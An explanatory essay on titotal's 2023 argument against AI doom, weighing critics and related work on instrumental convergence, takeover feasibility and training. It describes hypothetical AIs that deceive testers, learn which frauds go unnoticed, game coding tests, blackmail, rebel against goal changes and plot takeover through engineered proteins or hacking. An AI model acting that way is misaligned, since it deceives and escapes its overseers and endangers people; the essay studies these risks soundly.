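# The bullseye framework: titotal's case against AI doom

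## What does the essay claim, and how does it differ from other arguments against AI doom?

"The bullseye framework: My case against AI doom" is an essay about whether artificial intelligence will wipe out or permanently enslave humanity, an outcome known in this debate as doom. The pseudonymous writer titotal posted it in May 2023 on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, where people developed much of the case for doom. Titotal claims to have a PhD and work as a computational physicist, disclaims expertise in machine learning, and expects some of the essay's ideas to turn out wrong. Most of the essay condenses seven earlier posts into one argument. Titotal concludes that developers will probably build AIs that don't want to kill or enslave humanity before they build any that could.

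### The argument for doom and titotal's replies

The usual argument for doom starts from the range of all possible minds. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine might have no goal except making paperclips. Instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means to them. An AI with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of proving theorems would both do better with more computers and worse if someone switched them off. Together, these claims suggest that most possible minds, once powerful enough, would have reason to take what humans need and remove any humans who might interfere. The minds that would leave people alone make up a tiny part of the range, like the bullseye on a large target. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly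 the full range of human intellectual work, would then be hostile by default.

Titotal answers that nobody picks an AI at random from this range. Developers test the systems they build and discard the ones they dislike, so an AI that valued screaming profanities at everyone would not last long. Because developers are aiming for the safe region, or bullseye, we can infer little from its small size about where development will end up. Titotal also presents the reply from believers in doom, that training may move AI towards the bullseye and still miss because the AI learns to deceive its testers or the developers reward the wrong things. The argument then depends on how well selection works rather than on counting possible minds, and titotal admits to being quite uncertain about how well it works.

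The more distinctive reply is that an AI that wants to destroy humanity must also be able to, and countless possible AGIs would lack that power. Titotal notes that the eight billion humans alive today are general intelligences, and none of them could conquer the world. Even a very clever AGI might fail if its makers kept it in a box or if rival AGIs were hunting it. The two sides swap positions on this question, with the believer in doom now expecting development to carry AI to the target, the ability to conquer the world, and the sceptic expecting it to fall short. Titotal grants that the two cases are not equivalent, since an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself ever faster, is more plausible than a comparable explosion in good values, and one target may be vastly larger than the other.

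### Two targets and four outcomes

So there are two targets, safe values and the power to conquer the world, and the essay's main claim is about which of them AI hits first. Titotal calls an AI "x-risk motivated" if it wants to kill or enslave humanity and "x-risk capable" if it could defeat all of humanity by trying. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) The two questions give four outcomes:

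| | Does not want to kill or enslave humanity | Wants to kill or enslave humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **Could not defeat humanity** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| **Could defeat humanity** | Friendly superman | Human extinction |

A flawed tool can kill people, by accident or through misuse, but it can't kill everyone. The friendly superman can do near-miraculous things and may sometimes misunderstand what people want, but it doesn't end the world as a result. In the warning-shot cell, a hostile AI attacks, loses, and alerts people to the danger. Titotal expects AI to stay in the upper row for a very long time, long enough for people to make it safe, build defences with its help, or shut the research down.

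For any single AI, the risk is a product:

P(extinction) = P(motivated) × P(capable | motivated)

The last term is the chance that the AI could win, given that it wants to. This may be very different from the chance that an AI could win regardless of its motives, and titotal warns against simply multiplying the separate odds of motive and power. Suppose one AI in ten has the motive and one in a hundred has the power. One in a thousand has both if the traits are unrelated, but one in a hundred has both if every AI with the power also has the motive.

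Titotal's own example of a correlation between motivation and capability is awkward for the essay. Titotal suggests that weak AIs may not want to take over the world because they correctly see that they would fail. But if an AI acquires that ambition only when it can succeed, it goes straight from being a flawed tool to causing human extinction. P(capable | motivated) then approaches one, and there are almost no failed takeover attempts to provide the warnings on which much of the essay's later argument relies.

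The formula also covers only a single AI, and there is more than one to worry about. If each of a million independent AIs had a one-in-a-million chance of proving fatal, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. Real AIs are not independent, since many are copies of the same model, and titotal thinks humanity's odds would improve over time as people learned from failures and safe AIs helped with defence.

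A LessWrong reader, brunoparga, objected that the two targets are different in kind. Capabilities have a natural order, since someone who can lift 100 kg can also lift 80 kg, but goals do not. Covering the universe in paperclips is a bad goal only by human judgement, and nothing in the goal itself puts it closer to safety or further away. The objection does undermine the drawing of two targets, because the capability side is really a threshold, not a bullseye, and it is hard to say what distance from the centre would measure on the values side. The four-way table still works, because it needs only two yes-or-no questions, and each has an answer whether or not goals can be ordered.

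Part of the objection does apply to the race between the two targets, though. Once developers know how to build an AI that could conquer the world, they keep that knowledge, and their next system will probably be at least as capable. But they have to hit the values target again with each new system, because a company can train a harmless model and then, after changing its methods, a hostile successor. Reaching safe values first therefore helps less than it might seem, unless the safe AIs go on to hold off the unsafe ones, as titotal assumes they will.

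### What the essay concludes, and what it concedes

Titotal closes with a summary in four steps:

1. AGI is unlikely to be able to conquer the world, at least any time soon. The task is very hard, the AGI will have mental flaws, and failed early attempts will tip people off.
2. Building an AI that does not want to kill or enslave everyone is much easier than building one that is safe in general. Selection by developers, simple constraints, or assembly from specialised parts may be enough.
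3. AI will therefore probably become "non-omnicidal" before it becomes capable of omnicide.
4. Non-omnicidal AGI can then guard against hostile AGIs and malevolent people, and can keep later AGIs from turning omnicidal.

The third step does not quite follow from the first two. Even if one target is hard and the other fairly easy, developers can still reach the easy one second if they put most of their effort into the hard one. Companies compete on capability. They also work on safety, partly because customers dislike dangerous products, but titotal does not estimate how fast AI is approaching either target. The fourth step makes a large assumption in one short sentence, that defenders will keep the upper hand over every later generation of attackers.

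Titotal concedes a lot, writing that "large amounts of destruction and death" may lie on the path to safety, and that safety research may be part of that path as well. Titotal considers people who would use AI to do harm a much greater threat than rogue AI, and thinks those who work on AI risk should focus on them first. The essay's claim is also narrower than its title suggests, and easier to defend. Replying to a critic on LessWrong, titotal agreed that the essay mostly argues against imminent and certain doom, and that the longer term is much harder to predict.

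The essay is inconsistent about dates. Titotal declines to speculate about when AGI will arrive, then puts it "decades at minimum" away. One LessWrong reader complained that this remark made the whole essay less credible. None of the four steps includes a date, so an early AGI would not refute them directly. But the long stay in the upper row of the table depends partly on the pace of AI progress, and titotal's estimate now looks like a poor guess. By 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation most closely associated with the case for doom, were writing in *The Problem* that they could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and that they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades off.

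The essay ends with two imagined futures. Titotal claims only that each is far more likely than an accidental AI apocalypse, not that either is likely. In the first, hostile AIs keep failing. In the second, specialized AIs come to beat humans at every task, with a different AI best at each. The chess program Stockfish, for example, already beats ChatGPT at chess but loses to it at writing. Hundreds of thousands of such systems spread through the economy, and the first program to deserve the name AGI is a manager that passes each request to the right combination of them. If someone asks for a Renaissance-style painting of a particular park, the manager sends out a camera drone with a program that judges photographs, gives the best picture to an image generator, and has a robot apply the paint.

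People in this story expect the manager to start plotting, but it never does. Titotal does not settle on a reason. The parts may be too narrow to scheme, developers may weed out scheming because it wastes effort, or researchers may find a trick that prevents it. Some people still die because of misunderstood commands and deliberate misuse, and governments regulate strictly. Nobody pays for a single humanlike AI because the specialist AIs are already too good.

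As a forecast, this depends on specialists continuing to beat generalists. A LessWrong commenter doubted that they would, citing the "bitter lesson", the observation that general AI methods with more computing power tend to overtake methods tailored to one problem. Companies have since built general models and attached tools to them, which roughly resembles titotal's manager. But the manager in those systems is usually the smartest part, whereas titotal imagined one that might not be very smart and that people could easily replace if it misbehaved.

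### Which premise each argument denies

Other writers have argued on quite different grounds that AI will probably not destroy humanity, or at least that doom is far from certain. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer a way to sort these arguments. They reduce the case for doom to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful (able to threaten humanity's survival) and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. In each survival story, one of these premises is false. AI may never become that powerful, either because the science proves too hard (a "technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). Or it may become that powerful but not destroy humanity, either because its goals give it no reason to ("alignment") or because people can reliably detect and disable any AI that means to ("oversight").

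Titotal uses pieces of all four. The claim that early AGIs could not conquer the world describes a perhaps temporary technical plateau. Failed attacks might lead to a ban. The claim about values is a modest form of alignment, and the philosophers agree that survival requires only that AIs lack the goal of destroying humanity, not that they have admirable morals. Using safe AGIs to hunt unsafe ones is a form of oversight. Drawing on all four strengthens the case by the philosophers' own arithmetic, in which doom requires every layer of protection to fail. They calculate the chance of doom by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the chance of doom is 6.25%. It is one in ten thousand if each has a 90% chance, and about 66% if each has a 10% chance.

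Cappelen and colleagues also raise objections to every story, and some of them are strong objections to titotal's argument. Millions of AIs no cleverer than people might threaten humanity if they ran much of the economy and the weapons. The fact that no single human could conquer the world would then offer little reassurance, because organised groups of humans have conquered much of it. Harmless AIs also leave developers free to keep building stronger ones. And even if AI helps to make AI safer, precautions will sometimes lag behind new abilities, and over a long enough period one of those lags could be fatal. This is a serious objection to the last step of titotal's argument, although Cappelen and colleagues are considering a few thousand years and titotal is chiefly concerned with the arrival of AGI.

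Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objected to Cappelen and colleagues' case on motives, arguing that they had failed to show that extremely powerful AIs would enter into destructive conflict with humanity at all. This objection is close to titotal's doubt. Cappelen and colleagues answered in part that humanity might have no plausible way to deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself.

Most sceptics put more weight on a single premise than titotal does. In spring 2023, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was running an essay contest on AI timelines and risk. Its six winning essays, none of them by titotal, are a fair sample of the alternatives. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists one essay arguing that deceptive AI is less than 1% likely by default and another arguing that financial markets are not pricing in AGI, friendly or hostile,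 within 30 years.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) focus on AI motives in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods produce alien preferences, and that a strong enough AI with such preferences will kill everyone as a side effect. As evidence, they cite AI models that blackmailed people, cheated at programming tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognisably human vices. They add that training adjusts an AI's whole network directly, while evolution could shape human behaviour only through the genome, so a trained AI's motives should be easier to predict than the book's comparison with evolution implies.

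Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's claim that humanity gets only one try at making a superintelligence safe. They see a wide middle ground between a powerless AI and an unbeatable one, and they place Microsoft there because it is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. Titotal relies on the same middle ground, but expects the lessons to come largely from AIs that attack and lose. Barnett and colleagues expect them to come from ordinary faults that companies find and patch, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Their version is more optimistic, and they have an interest in it, since critics accuse their own company, Mechanize, of helping to bring on the catastrophe. It is also more vulnerable because it rests on the AI's motives. Human motives have produced plenty of conquest and slavery, as a commenter on the EA Forum more or less pointed out, and if a powerful AI shared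 those motives, little of the argument would remain. Titotal could still argue that taking over the world is difficult.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether intelligence would give an AI power. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to spread through the economy while institutions adjusted. An AI might perform extremely well in a laboratory and still control very little outside it, because organisations are slow to hand important decisions to systems that have not proved reliable. Titotal, a physicist, also doubts that intelligence brings the power to conquer, but because some problems are too hard to compute, and the experiments needed to get around this take time and may reveal the AI's plans. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be the weaker of the two if companies rushed to give AI control of everything,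 while titotal's would suffer more if an AI found good shortcuts through the science.

In an EA Forum review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a blogger went through the premises one at a time and estimated the chance that each fails. The reviewer gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe, and a 70% chance that better methods succeed if it does not. If all that fails, the reviewer gives a 60% chance that near-disasters lead people to shut AI down, and then a 20% chance that a hostile superintelligence could not kill or disempower everyone. Doom occurs only if none of these five things happens, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

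The reviewer's premises are much like titotal's, but the emphasis is nearly the reverse. The two steps about making AI safe reduce the reviewer's estimate of doom to about an eleventh of what it would otherwise be, while doubt about the AI's power reduces it by only a fifth. Titotal is more confident that AI will lack the power than that it will lack the motive, and gives no overall probability of doom. The reviewer considers a 2.6% chance of doom an emergency.

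Titotal's later posts mostly add to the 2023 position. Grilo (2024), in *titotal on AI risk scepticism*, lists two that followed the bullseye essay. In one, titotal investigates "diamondoid bacteria", a type of nanomachine that appears in some stories of AI takeover, and concludes that the necessary factories are many decades away at the current rate of research, though AI might speed that up somewhat. In the other, titotal argues that foolish AIs will overrate their chances and attack too soon, which would make warning shots more likely even if cautious AIs wait. In 2025 titotal published a long critique of the timeline models behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. "Slopworld 2035", from the same year, is about the dangers of mediocre AI, or in the earlier essay's terms, the damage that flawed tools can do without wanting to rebel.

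## Would early AGIs be too flawed to conquer the world?

Titotal gives three main reasons to think that early AGIs could not conquer the world. They would have mental flaws, they would run into problems that nobody can solve by thinking alone, and they might be teams of narrow programs instead of single brilliant minds. The essay adds that some would attack too early, though this would reflect their choices as much as their abilities. These limits only have to last long enough for people to prepare.

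### Flaws that training leaves behind

The argument about flaws comes from an earlier post, *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*. Its rule of thumb is that we should expect anything true of all complex software and of all humans and animals to be true of AGI too, unless there is a very good reason to think otherwise. All complex programs have bugs and all people have mental flaws, so AGI will probably be flawed as well.

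Training removes some flaws, because developers notice when an AI does badly at its task, but they are less likely to notice a flaw that never affects the task. Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories while playing some of the best chess in the world. Titotal expects AIs to be similarly lopsided, and especially unreliable at things nobody built them to do, such as conquering the world.

An AI might try to find and repair its own flaws, but it would have to use its flawed reasoning to do so. Titotal imagines an AI that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, but begins almost certain that the Earth is flat. The rule is:

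new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the AI puts the odds of a round Earth at one to a trillion, and each new piece of evidence is ten times as probable if the Earth is round as if it is flat (a likelihood ratio of ten). Twelve independent pieces bring the odds to even, and a few more make the AI nearly certain that the Earth is round. The AI can therefore recover from extreme overconfidence, unless it gives the round Earth a probability of exactly zero or believes that conspirators fake the evidence, which would make the evidence just as likely on a flat Earth. Titotal expects the AI to invent ever more elaborate conspiracies. That could happen, but only if the flaw also affects how the AI treats evidence against a flat Earth.

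Critics mostly accept that early AGIs will have flaws but doubt that those flaws will protect anyone. One commenter on the post called the argument a straw man because developers keep fixing software after its first release. In that commenter's view, the first version that works well enough to do much will have few enough bugs to be dangerous. Another commenter distinguished an AI competent enough to escape and attack from one competent enough to win, and flaws might keep an AI between those two levels for a while. On LessWrong, RobertM pointed out that an AI does not have to be perfect, only better than people in certain respects; human conquerors have also held many strange beliefs.

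An EA Forum reader named Erich asked whether conquest is so far from what AIs learn to do. Companies want AIs that can plan strategy, persuade people, secure computer networks, invent technology and run large organisations. Running a multinational company is much more like taking control of humanity than playing chess is like judging conspiracy theories. This seriously weakens the Fischer comparison, which works only if an AI's training doesn't cover the skills needed for a takeover.

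Vasco Grilo replied that no human is a leading specialist in all these fields, and that no single AI would be either. When Erich pressed him, Grilo agreed that one AI might outdo every human in all of them, and doubted only that it would also outdo all the other AIs. His argument was now that people would be safe because AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check, rather than because the AIs would be flawed.

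Flaws could still protect people if a takeover needed many steps, because small error rates add up. A twenty-step plan works about 54% of the time if each step has a 97% chance of working, and about 12% of the time if each has a 90% chance. But an AI that notices a mistake can often try again, so titotal's argument is more persuasive where mistakes are hard to undo or easy for people to see, and mistakes in physical experiments are often both.

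### Problems that thinking alone cannot solve

Eliezer Yudkowsky once wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. In April 2023 titotal replied that the video would not contain the necessary information. Both theories involve masses attracting each other, and a webcam can't detect the pull between ordinary objects. If two 100-gram apples hung 10 centimetres apart, their attraction would move each apple one or two trillionths of a metre in the time an ordinary camera takes to record three frames, which is far less than the width of an atom.

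Some readers defended Yudkowsky by imagining an AI with almost unlimited computing power that tries every possible explanation and favours the simplest. One guessed that general relativity would fit in less than a kilobyte of code, while a few images hold megabytes of data. Titotal answered that Newton's theory is even simpler. The dispute has little direct bearing on takeover because, as titotal acknowledged in a sequel, an AI with internet access could look up relativity on Wikipedia.

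In that sequel, "Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons", which appeared four days before the bullseye essay, titotal considers an AI that already knows the laws of physics and has to use them. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave in a material:

ĤΨ = EΨ

Here Ψ, the wavefunction, describes all the electrons together, E is their total energy, and Ĥ represents their motion and the forces on them. Because electrons repel one another, a computer can't solve for each one separately. It has to store a number for every possible arrangement of them all before it can start solving the equation. If it divides space into K points along each of three dimensions, one electron has K³ possible positions, and N electrons have K³ᴺ possible arrangements. With ten points per dimension, one electron requires a thousand numbers and two require a million. The 28 electrons in titotal's example, a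 salt crystal, require 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. One quick method, LDA, treats each electron as if it moved through a uniform soup of other electrons. A slower method, GW, represents their interactions much more accurately. Titotal gives rough running times on a 128-core supercomputer, assuming that the cost of LDA grows with the cube of the number of electrons and the cost of GW with the fourth power:

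| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Even GW is not always accurate. Titotal judges these methods by the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a semiconductor cannot have, which determines, for example, the colour of an LED. LDA's value is often off by a factor of two or more. In the 2006 results that titotal cites, the best version of GW was still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Titotal knew of no method that could guarantee an answer within 1% for every material.

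An AI could try to learn the answers from data instead, but the data also has errors. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* gives the example of germanium, a semiconductor that is listed as a conductor in the Materials Project, a database of simulated materials. Materials scientists have no large collection of experimental results like the one for proteins.

Titotal applies this to a takeover plan that Yudkowsky offered as a minimum estimate of what a superintelligence could do. In the plan, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that sends back proteins, and gets an unsuspecting person to mix them. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds better machines, and these eventually spread through the air and kill everyone at once. Titotal asks whether the AI could get each step right in its first few tries with almost no experiments. Titotal thinks deceiving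 the people involved would be easy, but designing the proteins probably would not work, since the AI would have to predict how they behaved as machines as well as how they folded. The weapon would then have to work in every human body, everywhere on the planet at the same moment. Titotal puts the chance that at least one step could not be solved by calculation alone at more than 99%.

The AI would then have to experiment, which takes time and might expose it. It might need to buy property, hire people and invent a cover story, and a failed test could alert someone. Titotal's later investigation of nanotechnology illustrates the difficulty. According to Grilo's compilation, scientists began a collaboration in the early 2000s to build complex structures, using tiny molecular cages to put reactive molecules in place. They found some promising designs for the first stages of depositing carbon,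 but the experiments failed because the scientists could not reliably image the diamond surface. A cleverer team might have solved this problem, but it would still have needed a laboratory.

The natural counterexample is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Exact calculation is infeasible for proteins too, but AlphaFold predicts their shapes very well by learning from known structures. Titotal accepted that machine learning might do something similar for band gaps but did not think it likely. Grilo, who admires titotal's posts, thought the argument did not rule out AI finding such shortcuts.

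It is unclear how far AlphaFold's success generalizes to other problems. Yudkowsky has argued that this success was predictable because evolution had repeatedly found proteins that fold reliably, which suggested that the problem had a helpful structure. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* disputes this. In July 2026, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute described a study in which AlphaFold2 and a similar program produced implausible structures for variant protein sequences (RPI, 2026). The programs had followed statistical patterns at the expense of the physics of folding, and the researchers advised scientists to check the results with physics-based methods. This supports titotal, since a nanofactory would probably need proteins unlike those in nature. But AlphaFold2 is now an old program, and an AI designing its own machine could choose proteins whose structures are easy to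 predict.

Max H, a LessWrong commenter, objected more broadly that theorems about hard problems describe how difficulty grows across a whole class of cases, and a particular case may still be easy. For example, perfect chess may be impossible to compute, but Stockfish still beats human players. Titotal had also argued that an AI could not guess someone's password on the first try from a week of conversation. Max H replied that a real AI would look for a bug in the computer system instead.

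Titotal agreed that hacking would be smarter, but objected to answering every refuted plan by saying that the AI would think of another. Someone could use the same reply to defend the claim that a newly started AI will kill everyone within a minute. The objection is fair, and people who predict doom should give some account of how it could happen. But the chess example is still a good one, because an AI in a conflict with humanity would need to find better moves than its opponents, whose calculations would also be imperfect.

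RobertM thought that hardly anyone's fear of doom depended on an AI having a plan that works without experiments. Approximate solutions are often good enough, and experiments might delay an AI by only a few months. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had predicted that everyone would die "shortly" after someone builds a too-powerful AI, which seems to leave little time for experiments. A delay of months would help only if people were watching for the right signs and could act on them.

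Experts can also be wrong about the limits of computation. Around 1960, Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers must take about n² steps, but a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, soon found a method that takes about n¹·⁵⁸. However, the same proportional cut in the exponent would reduce a task of 10⁸⁴ steps to more than 10⁶⁶, which is still infeasible.

The physics gives titotal good reason to doubt that an AI could invent a complicated physical weapon in secret and have it work the first time. But a takeover might not need such a weapon. An AI might use hacking, bribery or existing weapons, and one reader thought it would have much less to work out if AI controlled drones and factories in wartime.

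Experiments on software also take few resources and are hard to detect, since an AI can attack its own copy of a program repeatedly. Finding some important weaknesses doesn't require a laboratory. In 2022 researchers with ordinary computers broke SIKE and Rainbow, candidate US standards for encryption and digital signatures that had survived years of expert review. If an AI did such work for its own ends, the company running it might be the only one with a chance to notice.

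### One mind or many

Titotal expected AI to work like a relay team, with a manager program passing each task to a specialist. The winner of an Olympic triathlon is rarely a champion swimmer, cyclist or runner, because training for one event takes time from the others and each suits a different body. A team of the world's best swimmer, cyclist and runner would easily beat any triathlete. In 2023 ChatGPT often made illegal chess moves, which a chess engine can't do because its programmers built in the rules. Even an AI that could learn to play well might find it more efficient to use the engine, just as people use calculators instead of learning to do huge sums in their heads.

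Titotal thought a takeover might be harder for an AGI made of specialist programs under a manager. Each specialist would know little outside its field, and a brilliant chess program with the goal of escaping could communicate only in chess moves. But titotal worried that a manager allowed to alter its specialists, or build new ones, might learn to improve itself.

Jonas Hallgren, the LessWrong commenter who cited the bitter lesson against this forecast, also questioned the idea that a general AI has to sacrifice one skill for another. A triathlete has one body and limited time to train, but an AI could store a chess module and activate it when needed.

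The evidence so far favours Hallgren. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* argues that the leading language models are best at virtually every task that AI does well. Companies quickly adopt one another's innovations, and they gain more by using their computing power to train one large model than many narrow ones. By late 2026 general-purpose models led in mathematics, cryptography and coding. Specialised programs such as AlphaFold remained important in some sciences, but a company no longer had to combine many narrow programs to get broad ability.

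General models can use specialised tools. In 2023 titotal pointed to a plugin that let ChatGPT pass mathematical problems to Wolfram Alpha, a program built to solve them. RobertM was not reassured by this kind of arrangement, arguing that a superintelligence would write specialised programs just as people write chess engines, and that we can infer nothing from this about how capable the superintelligence itself would be.

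Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One*, take a view closer to titotal's. They argue that large, diverse groups usually make more intellectual progress than any single brilliant inquirer, and that we should expect the same of AI. But if they are right, a confederation of AIs could be more dangerous than a single one. Titotal's confederation would be reassuring only if its members were bad at working together on a takeover, even though their designers would have built them to work together on everything else.

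Vladimir Nesov questioned titotal's comparison of early AGIs to the eight billion humans who can't conquer the world. A human-level AI might think dozens of times faster than a person without resting, learn many things in parallel, and spend money to run more copies of itself as researchers. Ten thousand copies at thirty times human speed would do 300,000 years of human thinking in a year. Nesov thought some individual humans could already conquer the world if they had these advantages.

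This is a strong reply to the comparison with humans, though speed and numbers don't remove every limit that titotal describes. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so ten thousand copies of a model that believed the earth was flat would not correct one another. Thinking faster would not speed up chemical reactions. The copies would also need many computers, which people own and could switch off if they realised what was happening.

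## Would AGIs want to take over?

An AGI able to defeat humanity would also need a reason to do so. Titotal distinguishes between an AI that shares all human values and one that shares enough of them not to want to kill or enslave everyone. The first standard is very demanding, because people struggle even to define their values. The second is enough to avoid extinction, and titotal thinks developers will find it much easier to reach. An AI could meet it and still lie, flatter its users and break minor laws.

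To meet the lower standard, an AI must either care about people enough to work around them or want so little that people never get in its way. An absence of malice is not enough, because in most stories of doom the AI has nothing against people and kills them because they are in its way. Titotal mostly relies on AIs not wanting very much.

### Two meanings of instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence can mean that money, survival and other kinds of power help with most goals, or that agents will pursue these things so far that they destroy humanity. When titotal wrote that humans are evidence against instrumental convergence, an EA Forum reader asked whether people don't like money. Titotal agreed that they do, but replied that the case for doom switches from the obvious first meaning to the alarming second one. Titotal needs money to buy food, but doesn't try to acquire all the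 planet's wealth to fill the universe with food.

Titotal credited the philosopher David Thorstad with explaining the difference, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out in detail. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve a goal, and an agent that does pursue power may stop far short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons.

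Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize power-seeking mathematically in 2021. In a simple version of their argument, an AI can switch itself off or settle permanently in any of nine other states. If we assign ten different values to these ten outcomes at random, switching off will be best only one time in ten, so 90% of random goals give the AI a reason to stay on. They proved a similar result for much more complicated environments, where an agent does at least as well by keeping more options open under most ways of shuffling the values.

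Thorstad objects that the result depends on how we count the options. Suppose we replace the off state with "Dreamland", a network of states where the AI counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland's states make up 91 of the 100 possible outcomes, the same reasoning implies that 91% of random goals would send the AI there. But a sensible AI would presumably see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another, so we can learn little about which side it will choose by counting the options on each side.

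Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. If the values he places on those four outcomes were shuffled at random, he would prefer a crime three quarters of the time. That doesn't make him lucky not to be a criminal, because his values weren't set at random, and training doesn't set an AI's values at random either. This is a more exact form of titotal's reply that nobody picks an AI at random from the range of possible minds. It removes one argument for expecting hostile AI, but it isn't evidence of how well training works.

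Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. In Tarsney's model, an agent has random goals, chooses whatever best serves them, and has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes. Often two options can't be ranked by how much power they give the agent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one in four, leaving each of the others with a chance of one in twelve. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should choose the first option, which guarantees it an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a one-in-four chance of that outcome instead of one in nine.

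Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking it is risky. It is more useful for predicting what an AI would do if it had a good chance of gaining such power.

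This matters for titotal's favourite evidence, which is that billions of general intelligences, namely humans, already exist and almost none want to destroy humanity. titotal adds that evolution produced humans without any safety research, and claims to be unwilling to tear the Earth apart for a single goal even with godlike powers. On LessWrong, Max H and RobertM replied that humans do seek resources but can't take everything. Tarsney's result supports them, because people's restraint when conquest is impossible is weak evidence about what they would do if it were easy. Thorstad answers that most people find world domination unappealing, besides expecting to fail at it. That is probably true, though very few people have had enough power to test it.

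The human example refutes the claim that any general intelligence must have limitless ambitions, but it is less useful for predicting how often training will produce an AI with modest ambitions, or whether those ambitions would stay modest once the AI could take over. Seth Herd, another LessWrong commenter, replied that even a lazy agent could outcompete humanity. People have wiped out many species without being fanatical, often by taking their habitat. An AI with ordinary ambitions could be dangerous in the same way if it were far more capable than people and cared little about them.

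### Would training weed out fanatics?

In an earlier post, titotal argued against the idea that AGIs would be fanatical maximisers, which are AIs that pursue one fixed goal to the extreme regardless of the consequences. The argument assumes that AI improves fairly slowly and that conquering the world is hard.

The argument begins with training by trial and error. A training program makes many small changes to an AI's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and keeps the changes that raise its score. Titotal compares this to a walker who always heads uphill and reaches the top of a hill, though it may not be the highest. Looking for a higher one takes time and money. The AI also keeps whatever habits raised its score in training, even where they no longer work. An apple-picking robot that learned on red apples may pick anything red and be useless in an orchard of green apples.

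Titotal then imagines an AI that runs a red paint factory and tries out new methods. One day it chops off the arm of Bob, the security guard, and finds that this produces a lot of red liquid. It does the same to three of his colleagues, and somebody rips it off the wall and deletes it. An AI that arranged an occasional "accident" might get away with it, so titotal expects training to leave some hidden misbehaviour. But an AI that openly kills a hundred people gets deleted, and one that kills a million also brings down its company and burdens the whole field with regulation. Such an AI escapes punishment only if it defeats everyone. Titotal calls the range between mild misbehaviour and successful conquest "deletion valley", and an AI that enters it too early leaves no successors.

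By the time an AI is strong enough to take over, titotal expects it to have habits from a long period in which violence never worked. A rule against killing more than a certain number of people is simpler than the same rule with an exception for killing all eight billion. Titotal compares the process to dog breeding, which quickly makes animals docile. Developers give more computing power to AIs that let people switch them off, and get rid of those that resist.

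Fanaticism also makes an AI worse at its job. Titotal compares Fred, a fanatic, with Charlie, whose goals are flexible. When a shop owner wants an appealing colour for the storefront, Charlie suggests light green after a few days, while Fred takes a year to find a shade that is 2% better. Fred also has to divide its computing time between work and plotting. Upgrades are an even bigger problem for Fred. If the paint factory's owners decide to change its goal from red paint to blue, Fred stands to lose all the red paint it could ever have made, so it has to rebel immediately, however poor its chances. Charlie accepts the upgrade and starts making blue paint.

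The walker analogy is incomplete, because training may proceed in small steps, but the resulting AI doesn't have to plan in small steps. Developers train chess programs by gradual adjustment, and those programs still sacrifice a queen to win many moves later. An AI that understood its situation could see the far side of deletion valley and wait until it could cross, without ever having attacked anyone. Only its habits would hold it back, so the argument depends on what punishment teaches an AI.

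Vasco Grilo raised this problem under titotal's post by quoting an interview with Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk. Suppose an AI writes code that works only on the tests its developers use, and also fudges some financial records. If the developers notice only the bad code, they will punish that and keep rewarding the fraud. The AI might learn that deception is wrong, or it might learn which deceptions people miss, and its visible behaviour would improve in either case. Cotra worries that it would learn some of both. Titotal's argument works only if the AI learns that the behaviour itself is wrong, at least in the case of mass killing. A rule against killing is simple, which is some reason to think the AI would learn it.

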